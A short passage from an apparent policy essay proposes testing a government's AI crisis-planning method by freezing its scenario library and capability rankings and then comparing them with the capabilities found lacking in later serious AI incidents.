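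A government could test the crisis-planning method before a catastrophe. It could freeze the scenario library and capability rankings now, then record which capabilities it lacked in each serious AI incident over the next few years. If the missing capabilities usually ranked near the bottom, or the incidents resembled none of the scenarios, the government would know to change the scenarios before relying on them in a worse crisis.
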